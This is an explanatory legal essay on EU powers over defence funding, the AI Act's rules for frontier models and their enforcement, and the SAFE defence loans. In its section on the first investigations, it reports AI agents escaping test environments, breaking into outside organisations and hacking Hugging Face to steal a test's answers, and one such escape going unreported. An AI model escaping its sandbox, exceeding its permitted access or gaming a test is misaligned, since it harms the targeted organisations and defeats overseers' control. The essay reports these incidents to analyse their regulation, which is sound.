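- If defence, industry and research are equally important, the Fund needs both sets of articles, whose procedures are incompatible.
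- If the aim is industry and research, as the Commission said, the treaty's specific provisions on the Defence Agency still take precedence over its general ones on industry and research.

The third answer matters most because it applies even if one accepts the Commission's description of the Fund. Articles 42(3) and 45 TEU give the European Defence Agency the job of supporting defence research and helping to strengthen the defence sector's industrial base. Fischer-Lescano argues that the Commission may assist the Agency but may not build a rival organisation. Under the Fund, the Commission manages the money, and the Agency is only an observer on the committee that considers the Commission's plans.

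Article 179(3) TFEU poses a problem for this argument. It requires all the EU's research activities "under the Treaties" to follow the ordinary research rules, and the plural "Treaties" seems to include defence. Fischer-Lescano replies that the plural was an editorial change in the Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in 2009. The same treaty wrote the Agency's tasks into EU law, partly because countries wanted to choose whether to take part, and Denmark had opted out of EU defence policy altogether.

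The case also rests on two prohibitions, in Articles 40 and 41(2) TEU. Before the Lisbon Treaty, the EU's ordinary powers took priority where they overlapped with foreign and security policy, but Article 40 now protects both equally. In Fischer-Lescano's view, Article 41(2) rules out paying for weapons development grants from the EU budget, because they have "defence implications".

The argument from Article 41(2) is weaker than the others. It holds only if the spending falls under the foreign-policy chapter, which is the point in dispute. It also requires reading the article to cover any defence-related "measure", but the English text refers to "operations", which fits a military mission better than a research grant. The German text uses the broader word, and all language versions are equally authentic, so the wording cannot resolve the question.

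### The reply

*Strategic Autonomy in Military Production*, a 2023 article in the European Foreign Affairs Review, reaches the opposite conclusion about the legal basis. It finds that the TFEU gives the EU a power to support the defence industry's competitiveness, and that this power is legally separate from foreign and security policy. But the Fund is still politically subordinate to that policy, because the power serves the military aims that governments set under it.

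Both sides accept that the Fund serves defence. The treaties give the Agency a defence-industrial task, and the two sides disagree about whether that task belongs to the Agency alone. Fischer-Lescano thinks it does. On the 2023 article's reading, the industry power can operate alongside the Agency.

The article's reading of the treaties seems better, at least on industry. Under Article 45, the Agency shall "contribute to" identifying measures for the defence industry and carry them out "if necessary", wording that would not normally grant a monopoly. The security exemption for arms production would also be unnecessary if the TFEU did not apply to arms makers. Fischer-Lescano's complaint about the Agency is harder to answer, because a body with a treaty duty to support defence research should be more than an observer in the EU's largest programme for it.

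A practical drawback of the article's solution is that the Fund would be only as coherent as the common military aims it depended on. According to the article, consensus on those aims seemed far off even after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Why no court has settled it

No court appears to have ruled on the Fund's legal basis. The Court of Justice could have done so, since it has ordinary jurisdiction to review an industrial regulation and, as Horn explains, can also decide whether a measure falls under foreign policy or the EU's other powers.

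Finding someone to challenge the regulation in court was difficult because the governments and institutions that can most easily challenge an EU act had all supported it. All 27 governments voted for it, according to *The European Defence Fund* (Turek, 2024). They included Denmark, although its opt-out would have excluded it from a measure adopted under the defence articles. The deadline for a direct challenge, two months after publication, passed in the summer of 2021.

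Fischer-Lescano had also suggested a challenge in the German Federal Constitutional Court, which can examine whether the EU has exceeded its powers. A company that the Commission turns down for a grant could still challenge the regulation indirectly in the EU courts, by contesting the refusal and arguing that the regulation is invalid. But a company that wants the money has little reason to argue that the Fund should not exist.

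The judges have not ruled on the Fund's legal basis, so it may still be unsound. In 2025, Horn still expected disputes over whether the EU's newer defence initiatives belong under industrial policy or defence policy. A judgment on the Fund would have settled much of that question.

### Did the Commission take over?

Haroche argues that the Commission was becoming a defence actor in its own right. He interviewed 23 people between September 2017 and March 2018, including officials from the Commission, national governments and the Defence Agency, and members of the European Parliament. In his account, the Commission supplied the idea, found the legal route and used its budget to enter the field. One interviewee said, "Every time the EU budget is involved, the Commission has the upper hand."

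To win political support, the Commission had to present the Fund as a strategic project, but the more it did so, the less convincing Article 173 looked as a legal basis. German Social Democrats and members of the left-wing group in Parliament raised this objection. A Commission official told Haroche, "The legal framework is just a framework. It is not the objective." A judge trying to determine the measure's main aim might have treated that remark as evidence against relying on Article 173.

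The rival view is that governments stayed in charge and merely used the Commission to manage the money. Commissioner Jyrki Katainen promised that they would "remain in the driving seat", and Haroche himself provides much evidence for this view. France first wanted a board of national defence officials to write the Fund's work programme by unanimous vote. The Legal Service rejected that as incompatible with EU rules, but governments got a committee with more power than usual. The Commission needs the committee's explicit approval, by qualified majority, for the annual work programme and for the choice of projects. If the committee gives no opinion, the Commission cannot act.

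The regulation also protects governments in other ways. The research and equipment it supports must fit military priorities that the member states have agreed under foreign and security policy. Member states remain free to decide on arms exports, and the EU owns none of the products that its development grants help create. Governments also approve the guarantees that foreign-controlled companies must provide.

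Governments kept control as a group, but individual governments lost their veto. A government that opposes a proposal in the Fund's committee needs enough allies to prevent a qualified majority. The Commission also writes the first draft of every work programme, an advantage that a committee meeting a few times a year cannot easily match. Haroche finished the interviews before the Fund existed, so they are better evidence of what officials hoped for and feared than of who prevails in the committee.

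### A rule on autonomous weapons

Article 10(6) of the regulation contains a rule on military AI that denies funding to the development of lethal autonomous weapons without "the possibility for meaningful human control over ..." in strikes against humans. Selection means choosing a target, and engagement means attacking it.

The industrial programme had no such rule and excluded only products that international law prohibits. The preamble of the European Union's 2018 regulation said only that funding for weapons designed to kill "without any human control" should depend on how international law developed. The Commission's proposal for the Fund repeated this, but Parliament insisted on a binding exclusion.

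Parliament's first version was broader. It excluded lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control over "selecting and attacking individual targets", whether or not the targets were people. The final text covers only strikes against humans and requires only the "possibility" of control. It also allows funding for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

Turek, a data protection lawyer at the European Parliament writing in a personal capacity for the campaign group Article 36, calls the regulation the first legally binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. Turek notes that some governments that voted for it had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks. By accepting the phrase in the regulation, they made it harder to argue that it is too vague for law.

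However, meaningful human control is not among the 24 terms the regulation defines. In practice, much depends on the ethics review, in which applicants must state which functions of a weapon will be autonomous and whether AI could make it indiscriminate. If AI supports human decisions, they must explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of the process. The Commission then screens the answers with the help of outside experts, and can write conditions into the grant agreement. It recruits the experts through defence ministries, industry and research institutes, among others. Their names are secret, so an outsider has little chance of finding out how strictly they apply the test.

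The rule leaves a lot of military AI untouched:

- A weapon that people can control, but that can also operate without them, arguably meets the requirement of a "possibility".
- A system that attacks radar stations or empty vehicles is not designed for strikes against humans, even if people may be nearby.
- Software that recognises targets or coordinates drones may be eligible as a component, although someone could later build it into a prohibited weapon.
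- Governments can develop the excluded weapons with their own money, and companies can sell them where national law permits.

The last and by far the largest gap is that the rule does not cover a developer that supplies an AI model to a national army under a national contract. IAI, an Italian institute for international affairs, puts member states' own spending on defence research and development at €13 billion in 2024. The Fund averages about €1.35 billion a year, even after its increase.

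It is also unclear whether the rule still applies to a product after the project ends. The regulation requires companies to repay their grants if they transfer ownership of the results outside the EU and its associated countries against the EU's security interests. It has no similar clause for a government that buys an EU-funded drone and later removes the human controls.

Still, neither Article 173 nor the defence articles would have let the EU pass a general ban. As a funding condition, the rule needed only a majority of governments and the consent of the companies that wanted the money. It may also affect more than the EU's share of a project, because partners who need the grant have to design the whole weapon to comply.

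### A pilot, a programme and a department

The research pilot was cheap and needed no regulation of its own, so opponents had little to contest. But it established that the EU budget could pay for defence research. The industrial programme that followed had a full regulation under Article 173, with funding rates, rules on foreign ownership and a committee of member states. The Fund kept many of these provisions, which governments had already accepted once by 2021.

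The pilot was much less useful as a test, because the Commission proposed the €13 billion Fund while the pilot was still running, when few results could have been available. The Fund's regulation requires the Commission to report on the lessons of both earlier programmes, but by then the legislators had committed almost €8 billion.

The Commission also needed more staff to manage the money. "We cannot manage €1 billion with 15 guys," an interviewee told Haroche. The Commission's industry department, which had one unit working on defence, added a second in January 2018 and recruited experts from national administrations. France was keen to send some, partly to promote strategic autonomy against colleagues who preferred open competition. Officials had long dismissed a separate defence department as premature, but by early 2018 some thought it likely. By 2021 the Commission had a Directorate-General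 for Defence Industry and Space, which Carnegie, an American think tank, counts among the main signs of the EU's growing ambitions in defence. A commissioner for defence followed in Ursula von der Leyen's second term as Commission president.

With a department and a regulation in place, the EU could extend the Fund by amending the regulation. In December 2025 it opened the Fund to Ukraine, let member states transfer some of their other EU money into it and allowed outside bodies, including non-EU countries, to contribute. By then the EU had also adopted separate programmes for ammunition and joint arms purchases.

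## 2021 to 2026: how a single-market law gave the Commission control over frontier models

On 21 April 2021, the Commission proposed a general law on artificial intelligence. The EU treaties contain no power over AI, so the Commission relied on two powers that member states had granted for other purposes. The preamble of the final law, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*, cites Article 114 TFEU, the single-market power, and Article 16 TFEU, on the protection of personal data. Under Article 1 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the law's purpose is to improve the internal market and promote the uptake of AI.

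The Commission modelled the bill on EU product-safety law. It wanted to ban a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities, and to set safety requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies would check their high-risk systems against these requirements before selling them, and attach the CE mark that toys and electrical goods also carry. Most other AI would face few rules or none. The bill classified each system by its intended purpose, so it had no obvious place for a language model that could serve many purposes.

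### "Incidental" effects on the police

The bill classed some policing tools as high-risk and restricted police use of live facial recognition in public places. This raised the question of whether the law belonged, at least partly, under Article 87(2) TFEU, the treaty article on police cooperation. The Council's legal service concluded in a 2022 opinion that it did not. Statewatch's *Council Legal Service says police cooperation legal basis "is not justified"* quotes the opinion at length.

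The lawyers applied the main-aim test. None of the bill's stated aims concerned public security, and its conditions for selling and using products applied to every user. Its effects on police forces were therefore indirect and "incidental" and could not determine the legal basis. But the lawyers concluded that the limits on biometric data served to protect personal data, an aim as important as the market aim and inseparable from it, so the bill needed Article 16 as well as Article 114.

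This argument is convincing for the high-risk rules. A company that sells the same analysis software to police forces in five countries has a problem if each country sets its own requirements. The argument is less convincing for facial recognition, because a rule on when the police may scan a crowd has little to do with the sale of cameras. In the data storage case, the Court of Justice had stressed that the directive left police access to national law. Article 16 therefore has to support most of the rules on police use of biometrics. As a result, Denmark and Ireland, which have opt-outs from EU policing law, do not have to apply some of them.

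The lawyers were assessing the Commission's proposal, which had no rules for general-purpose models. Their view of its main aim is therefore weak evidence about the part of the Act that matters most for frontier AI.

### General-purpose models enter the bill

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later, according to European Sources Online, the Council adopted its position on the bill. That position left most of the detail on general-purpose AI to later Commission rules. Parliament went further in June 2023, adding duties for developers of "foundation models", its term for large models that other companies build on. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Negotiators nevertheless agreed on binding rules in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

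The late addition of rules for models weakened the documentary record supporting the law. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment did not examine such rules, whereas in *Vodafone* the Court had relied on an impact assessment to accept that national laws were likely to diverge. This gap probably does not invalidate the law, since in 2019 the Court upheld a firearms directive that had no impact assessment because the legislators had enough other information.

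### The rules for models

Developers that offer a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines partly by their "significant impact on the Union market". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

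Capabilities are hard to measure, so the legislators added a presumption based on computation. Under *Article 51, EU AI Act*, a model counts as having high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common estimate for the training of an ordinary language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is less capable than meeting the threshold suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the size of its dataset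 and its number of registered users.

Developers of models with systemic risk have four further duties. They must:

- evaluate the model, partly by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against security threats.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example if better algorithms make models more capable for the same computation. The Commission does this by delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to block a delegated act, and the Council needs a qualified majority, so no single government can veto one.

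The treaties allow such delegation only for "non-essential elements" of a law. The numerical threshold probably qualifies, even though it decides which companies bear the heaviest duties, because the legislators settled the essential point themselves when they chose high-impact capabilities as the criterion, and the threshold only helps to measure them. That argument would fail if the Commission moved the threshold for a reason unrelated to measuring those capabilities, such as to spare a European developer.

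### A voluntary code that is hard to ignore

The duties on systemic risk are only a few lines long. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets them out in more detail. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last of these concerns only models with systemic risk. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, the Commission has named four systemic risks: help with biological attacks, loss of control of a model, offensive cyber operations and large-scale manipulation.

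By signing the code, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Meta refused to sign.

The code is not formally binding. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and confirms that they grant no presumption of conformity, which is the assumption by regulators that a company complies with the law. Companies get that presumption if they follow the EU's official technical standards. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal act that would have made it valid throughout the EU.

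The code matters more in practice than this suggests. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, says the AI Office now expects developers either to sign the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Companies that refuse to sign still have to show that they do something equivalent, so the code serves as a benchmark for them too. Representatives of the member states helped to assess the code, but Parliament never voted on it.

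### An office older than its law

On 24 January 2024, seven weeks before Parliament approved the Act, the Commission adopted a decision establishing the AI Office. Because the Commission can organise its own departments, it needed no new legal basis and no vote by Parliament or the Council. The Office had no powers over companies at first, but it could recruit staff and prepare for the new law, much as the Commission's industry department had expanded its defence staff while the European Defence Fund was still a proposal.

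Parliament's 2023 position called for an independent EU body with its own legal personality, but the December 2023 agreement put the office inside the Commission. The Commission's January decision therefore carried out a political deal that had already been made. The Act then defined the AI Office by reference to that decision and provided that any mention of the Office means the Commission itself.

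The Office has no independence from the Commission. As *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* explains, it belongs to DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, and uses that department's staff. The department also promotes Europe's AI industry. A separate agency might have been better protected from that conflict of interest but harder to set up, since the *Meroni* case law would have limited its discretion.

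### The powers that began in August 2026

The rules for new models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, lists the articles that became enforceable on 2 August 2026.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
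| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Request compliance, safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model |
| 101 | Impose fines |

A request under Article 93 is close to an order, because the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to developers with turnover above €500 million. Since 10 August, an implementing regulation has governed how developers must provide access to a model, how the Commission picks independent experts and how companies can respond to preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

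The Next Web reported that in the months before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that access would become mandatory where necessary once the new powers began (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

The Office has few staff to use these powers. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 in July 2026, by The Next Web's count. The title of Pisonero Hernández's report says 40 of 140 work on AI safety, which is consistent with that count if a few of them work in other units. Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission in May that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. The Omnibus now requires the Office to have adequate resources,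 but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it does not itself provide any money.

A scientific panel partly makes up for the lack of staff. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They must be independent of AI developers and serve renewable two-year terms. The panel can decide by simple majority to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert lets the Commission use its powers to demand information, evaluate the model and request measures, and can lead it to designate the model as a systemic risk. However, the panel cannot force the Commission to act.

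### The first investigations

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. The office asked developers how they protect their models, whether they allow independent outside testing and how they monitor models after release, Soares reports. Developers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their extra duties. The Commission also sent many requests about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

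By then the Office had more urgent matters to look into. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had broken into three outside organisations during testing, and in September Google disclosed a similar incident with Gemini. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not reported an earlier escape, in May, although the Act required it to. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that he had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog.

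On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

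Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not publicly fined a developer or restricted a model under these rules.

The companies' best defence is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both escapes happened during tests, and Constantin reports that lawyers told Euronews's reporter this puts them outside the Office's authority. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and attacking Hugging Face was not the agents' intended purpose.

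The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risks, including loss of control, apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. The notification rule supports this, because a developer may have to notify the Commission before it has finished training. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation and relies on concepts such as "placing on the market".

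One of the two OpenAI models that escaped was the flagship Sol, according to The Next Web. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, an exemption for unreleased models would hardly protect the company. When journalists asked in September which versions were available in the EU, the Commission declined to answer, Cornelißen notes.

The power to restrict models also has a practical weakness. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer can say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut down the model and now uses another. New models arrive every few weeks, so a regulator that needs months to assess replies may restrict a model that nobody uses any more.

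### Does loss of control obstruct trade?

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down a model. The Act's articles require developers to deal with systemic risks but do not name this one. A recital mentions problems of control, and the code of practice lists loss of control among the risks that signatories must assess. If the Commission fined a developer for skipping that assessment, the developer could argue that Article 114 cannot support such a duty.

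The Commission would have to show that national rules differed, or were likely to differ, in a way that obstructed trade. It could argue that a developer sells one model in all 27 countries. If France required a shutdown test, Germany an outside audit and Spain a licence, the developer would have to meet all three requirements or leave some of those countries, and local companies there that had built products on the model would lose access to it. A national regulator had already taken a model off its market in 2023, when Italy's data protection authority, acting on privacy grounds, ordered restrictions that made ChatGPT unavailable there for about a month.

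The developer has a good answer, because no member state appears to have been preparing a law on loss of control when legislators adopted the Act. Three of the largest had just argued against any binding rules for models, and governments that oppose rules are unlikely to write conflicting ones. The incidents of 2026 have made national laws more likely, but the Court assesses an act on the facts at the time of its adoption.

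The Commission would probably still win on this point. The Court accepts laws that pre-empt likely national measures, and does not require a link with trade in every situation a law covers. It would probably consider the threat of fragmentation for general-purpose AI as a whole, without requiring a separate obstacle to trade to justify each duty. ChatGPT had already put AI on the political agenda in every capital, and the three governments that opposed strict rules in November 2023 did not rule out making their own.

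The duty must also genuinely help to remove the obstacle. For models on sale it does, because a single risk assessment and a single regulator replace what could have been several. This is much harder to show for unreleased models. A model that never leaves a laboratory in California does not cross any border in the EU, so the legal basis is weakest for the Commission's claim that the duty starts with pre-training. The Commission could reply that developers train these models in order to sell them, and that flaws from training are difficult to remove later. The Court also let the EU cap the tar in cigarettes made for export because they might come back illegally, and an escaped agent can similarly reach European companies without anyone selling it to them.

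If both requirements are met, the legislators' obvious safety motive does not invalidate the duty. The duty is therefore probably lawful for models that a developer sells or plans to sell in the EU. A developer would have the strongest case against it for a model kept permanently for the developer's own use. Judges could avoid that problem without annulling anything by reading the research exemption broadly. The Act's market basis would then limit what the AI Office can investigate.

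### More supervision in Brussels

The Digital Omnibus, which Parliament and the Council adopted in July 2026, was supposed to simplify the AI Act. It postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 but also gave the AI Office more power.

The Commission already had exclusive authority over general-purpose models. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office also becomes the only supervisor of AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, such as ChatGPT. This rule has exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure, law enforcement, banking and the courts. If an unrelated company builds an assistant on OpenAI's model, a national authority normally supervises that assistant. The Office also takes over supervision of AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

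A national authority that suspects a breach by a system the Office supervises can only ask the Office to look into it. The Office then has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. It must notify a country's authority before taking a system off that country's market, but it does not need the authority's consent.

Slow national governments made it easier to justify transferring decisions to the Commission. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that one week before the August 2025 deadline, 13 member states had not announced which authorities would enforce the Act. Gao reports that by March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single point of contact. The Court's short-selling judgment also supports the transfer, since it allowed a similar one to an EU body.

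The Omnibus cites only Article 114, not Article 16, even though it lets more companies process sensitive personal data to detect bias in AI. Legislators follow the same procedure under both articles, so the omission probably changes little.

### What member states can no longer regulate

*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the Common Market Law Review, argues that the Act's main effect is to prevent member states from writing their own AI rules, which lawyers call pre-emption. The Act occupies nearly the whole policy field, so it blocks national rules even for systems on which it imposes no duties. The usual debate misses this effect and focuses on the Act's detailed requirements, which apply to only a small share of AI systems. The article calls the Act a "constitutional oddity" because, on this account, it removes far more regulation, actual or potential, than it adds.

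The Act's first recital supports the argument, stating that the regulation prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it explicitly authorises them to. For example, the Act might stop a government from requiring licences for AI companion apps, even though the Act itself requires little of such apps beyond telling users that they are talking to a machine.

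The effect may be smaller than the article suggests. The Act expressly lets countries protect workers better and restrict biometric identification further. It also leaves in place general laws on crime, consumer protection and liability, which apply to AI too. A country could probably still require age checks for all online services that might harm children, whether or not they use AI. The courts will have to decide where an AI rule ends and a general rule begins.

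If the article is right, the legal basis becomes more secure, because a law that removes national rules clearly serves the single market. Marusvić describes the Act as part of a shift towards a "common regulated market", in which the EU builds public values into its market rules. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act* also describes the EU as building a market, but finds that most of it has no AI-specific rules.

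Pre-emption makes the AI Office's decisions about frontier models unusually important. If the Office chooses not to pursue a loss-of-control incident, a national regulator cannot enforce the Act's model rules in its place. A government that no longer trusted the Office could still act to protect its own national security, which is outside the Act's scope.

### When soldiers and civilians use the same model

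Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whether an army, a private contractor or anyone else operates them. *Enforcement spotlight* (2026), a review by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, reports that France led the effort to widen this exclusion, with support from Italy and Sweden. The three governments wanted public surveillance to stay outside the Act whenever a state invokes national security.

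The treaties leave national security to the member states, so a market law could regulate little in that area, though it could have covered more than it did. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that governments cannot escape EU privacy law simply by citing national security when they make telephone companies store data. By extending the law's national security exclusion to private companies, the legislators exempted some activity that the Court might have let them regulate.

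The word "exclusively" matters most for frontier AI, because developers sell the same models to businesses, the public and armed forces:

- If an army uses a model that is also on general sale, the developer still has to meet the Act's duties for that model. The army's own use stays outside the Act.
- If the developer builds a special system for a defence ministry, that system is outside the Act, but the general model underneath it is not.
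- If someone later uses a military system for ordinary policing or disaster relief, the Act applies to it from then on. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify says that even a brief civilian use is enough (Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*).
- A model that a developer builds only for an army is probably outside too, although the exclusion mentions AI systems and not models.

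The AI Office can therefore ask whether a model on general sale might escape human control, but not whether an army relies on it to choose targets. If the Commission had a model withdrawn from the EU market, a defence ministry could presumably keep using a copy on its own servers.

Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi, a digital rights group, told Besliu that checking a military system only when it enters civilian use is too late, because by then regulators can't fully examine how its makers collected the data and trained the model. Gambula replied that armed forces already impose purchasing and certification standards that are mandatory in practice. Those standards may well make a system reliable, but an army has little reason to test whether it treats job applicants or asylum seekers fairly.

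The European Defence Fund adds to the problem by paying for military AI that companies could adapt for civilian customers. One of its projects, FaRADAI, received €18 million to develop AI for military settings where data is scarce. Besliu found that no EU institution has the authority to track such systems after a project ends. The Fund has a rule on human control, but the AI Act has no equivalent for weapons that governments finance themselves.

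## 2022 to 2026: EU emergency loans, AI computing and public purchasing

The European Defence Fund pays for the development of new weapons. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, European armies more urgently needed existing types of shells and missiles, which were in short supply. The EU responded by funding arms factories and joint purchases, relying mainly on the industry power, as it had for the Fund.

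| Programme | Adopted | EU budget | Legal basis | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | July 2023 | €500 million | Articles 114 and 173 TFEU | Ammunition and missile production |
| EDIRPA | October 2023 | €300 million | Article 173 TFEU | Joint purchases by member states |
| EDIP | December 2025 | €1.5 billion | Mainly Article 173 TFEU | Arms production, joint purchases, Ukraine's defence industry |

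Parliament voted on all three. Another programme may follow, because Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in July 2026 on AGILE, which would give small companies €115 million for new defence technology (European Parliament, *EU defence innovation*, 2026). AGILE would cover AI, among other technologies (European Parliament, *MEPs back new EU defence innovation programme*, 2026).

### €150 billion in emergency loans

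Security Action for Europe (SAFE) is about 65 times as large as those three programmes combined. It lets the Commission borrow up to €150 billion on the financial markets and lend it to member states to buy arms. The Commission proposed it on 19 March 2025, and the Council adopted it on 27 May under Article 122 TFEU, the emergency power, which gives Parliament no vote.

Under the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1106* (2025), governments can get 15% of a loan in advance, normally repay no principal for the first ten years, and have up to 45 years to repay in full. The EU budget guarantees the debt. Parliament's negotiators concluded that the EU would have to keep room in its finances for 35 years from 2036 in case a government failed to repay, according to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*.

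To get a loan, a government sends the Commission an investment plan. The Commission assesses the plan and the Council approves the loan. The regulation also has strict rules on suppliers:

- At least two countries must normally take part in a purchase.
- Contractors must be based in the EU, Ukraine, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. If a company from elsewhere controls them, they need a security screening or guarantees approved by their host government.
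- Components from outside this area can make up at most 35% of the estimated cost of a product's components.

AI is one of SAFE's priority areas and falls into a category with an additional rule. The contractor must be free to change the product's design without restrictions from another country and have the legal right to replace any component that such restrictions affect. A European company that builds a drone-control system around an American model could fail this test if the developer's terms limit military use or allow the developer to cut off access. The company would need the right to switch to another model and, in practice, a good enough model to switch to. SAFE may therefore influence which models arms manufacturers choose, although it imposes no duties on AI developers.

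Nineteen member states applied for loans. The Commission approved the last application, Hungary's request for €5.4 billion, in October 2026, which left just over €21 billion for another round, according to Euronews' *Brussels approves Hungary’s €5.4bn defence loan* (2026). Hungary had earlier declared that it could not support instruments financed by joint EU debt. Euronews' *The path to SAFE II* (2026) reported that policymakers were already considering a second version of SAFE in June, and that countries near Russia wanted grants instead of loans.

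### Parliament's case against the Council

Parliament objected to having no vote on SAFE, not to its aims. Its legal affairs committee decided unanimously that Article 122 was the wrong legal basis, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament’s Committee on Legal Affairs considers use of Article 122 inappropriate*. Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, then wrote to the Commission and the Council. Senior finance officials from the member states agreed only to "take note" of the letter and "move on", as Thomas reported in *EU Officials Ignore Legal Warning On Defence Loans*.

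Parliament brought Case C-560/25 in August 2025. The Council of the EU's *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025) summarises its two pleas:

1. SAFE does not meet the conditions of Article 122. Its aim and content are industrial policy in the field of defence, so the right basis was Article 173.
2. The Council did not adequately explain its choice of legal basis, as Article 296 TFEU requires.

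SAFE's text provides good evidence for the first plea. Its full title refers to the "Reinforcement of the European Defence Industry". One of its stated aims is to speed up that industry's "adjustment to structural changes", a phrase that closely follows the wording of Article 173. EDIRPA, which also supports joint arms purchases, is based on Article 173.

The second plea concerns the regulation's citation of Article 122 as a whole, which doesn't specify whether it relies on the paragraph on economic measures or the one on financial assistance. Mattis Leson argues in Verfassungsblog's *Moving towards a SAFE Defense Policy in Europe* (2025) that the Council should have cited both paragraphs, because SAFE lends money and also speeds up purchasing. Citing the article as a whole makes it unclear which paragraph's conditions apply.

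The Council's written defence was due on 7 November 2025. Such pleadings are normally confidential, but the regulation's preamble sets out the main argument, which is that Europe's security had deteriorated sharply since the start of 2025 and member states had to spend huge sums at once, which could strain their public finances through no fault of their own.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing the Security Action for Europe (SAFE)* (2025) adds that Article 122 covers more than financial crises and gives the Council broad discretion. It cites the precedent of SURE, a 2020 scheme that lent governments money to protect jobs during the pandemic. It also warns that if governments rushed to buy arms separately, they would drive up prices and buy mostly from companies outside the EU.

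#### Was it an emergency?

Leson argues that Article 122 is for sudden shocks. By 2025 Russia's full-scale war was three years old, and American governments had been telling Europe to spend more on defence since at least the Obama administration. In Leson's view, Europeans got into this situation "with open eyes".

This is only partly convincing, because a well-known risk can still become an emergency. In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing some intelligence with it. Governments could reasonably conclude that they had much less time to rearm than they had thought.

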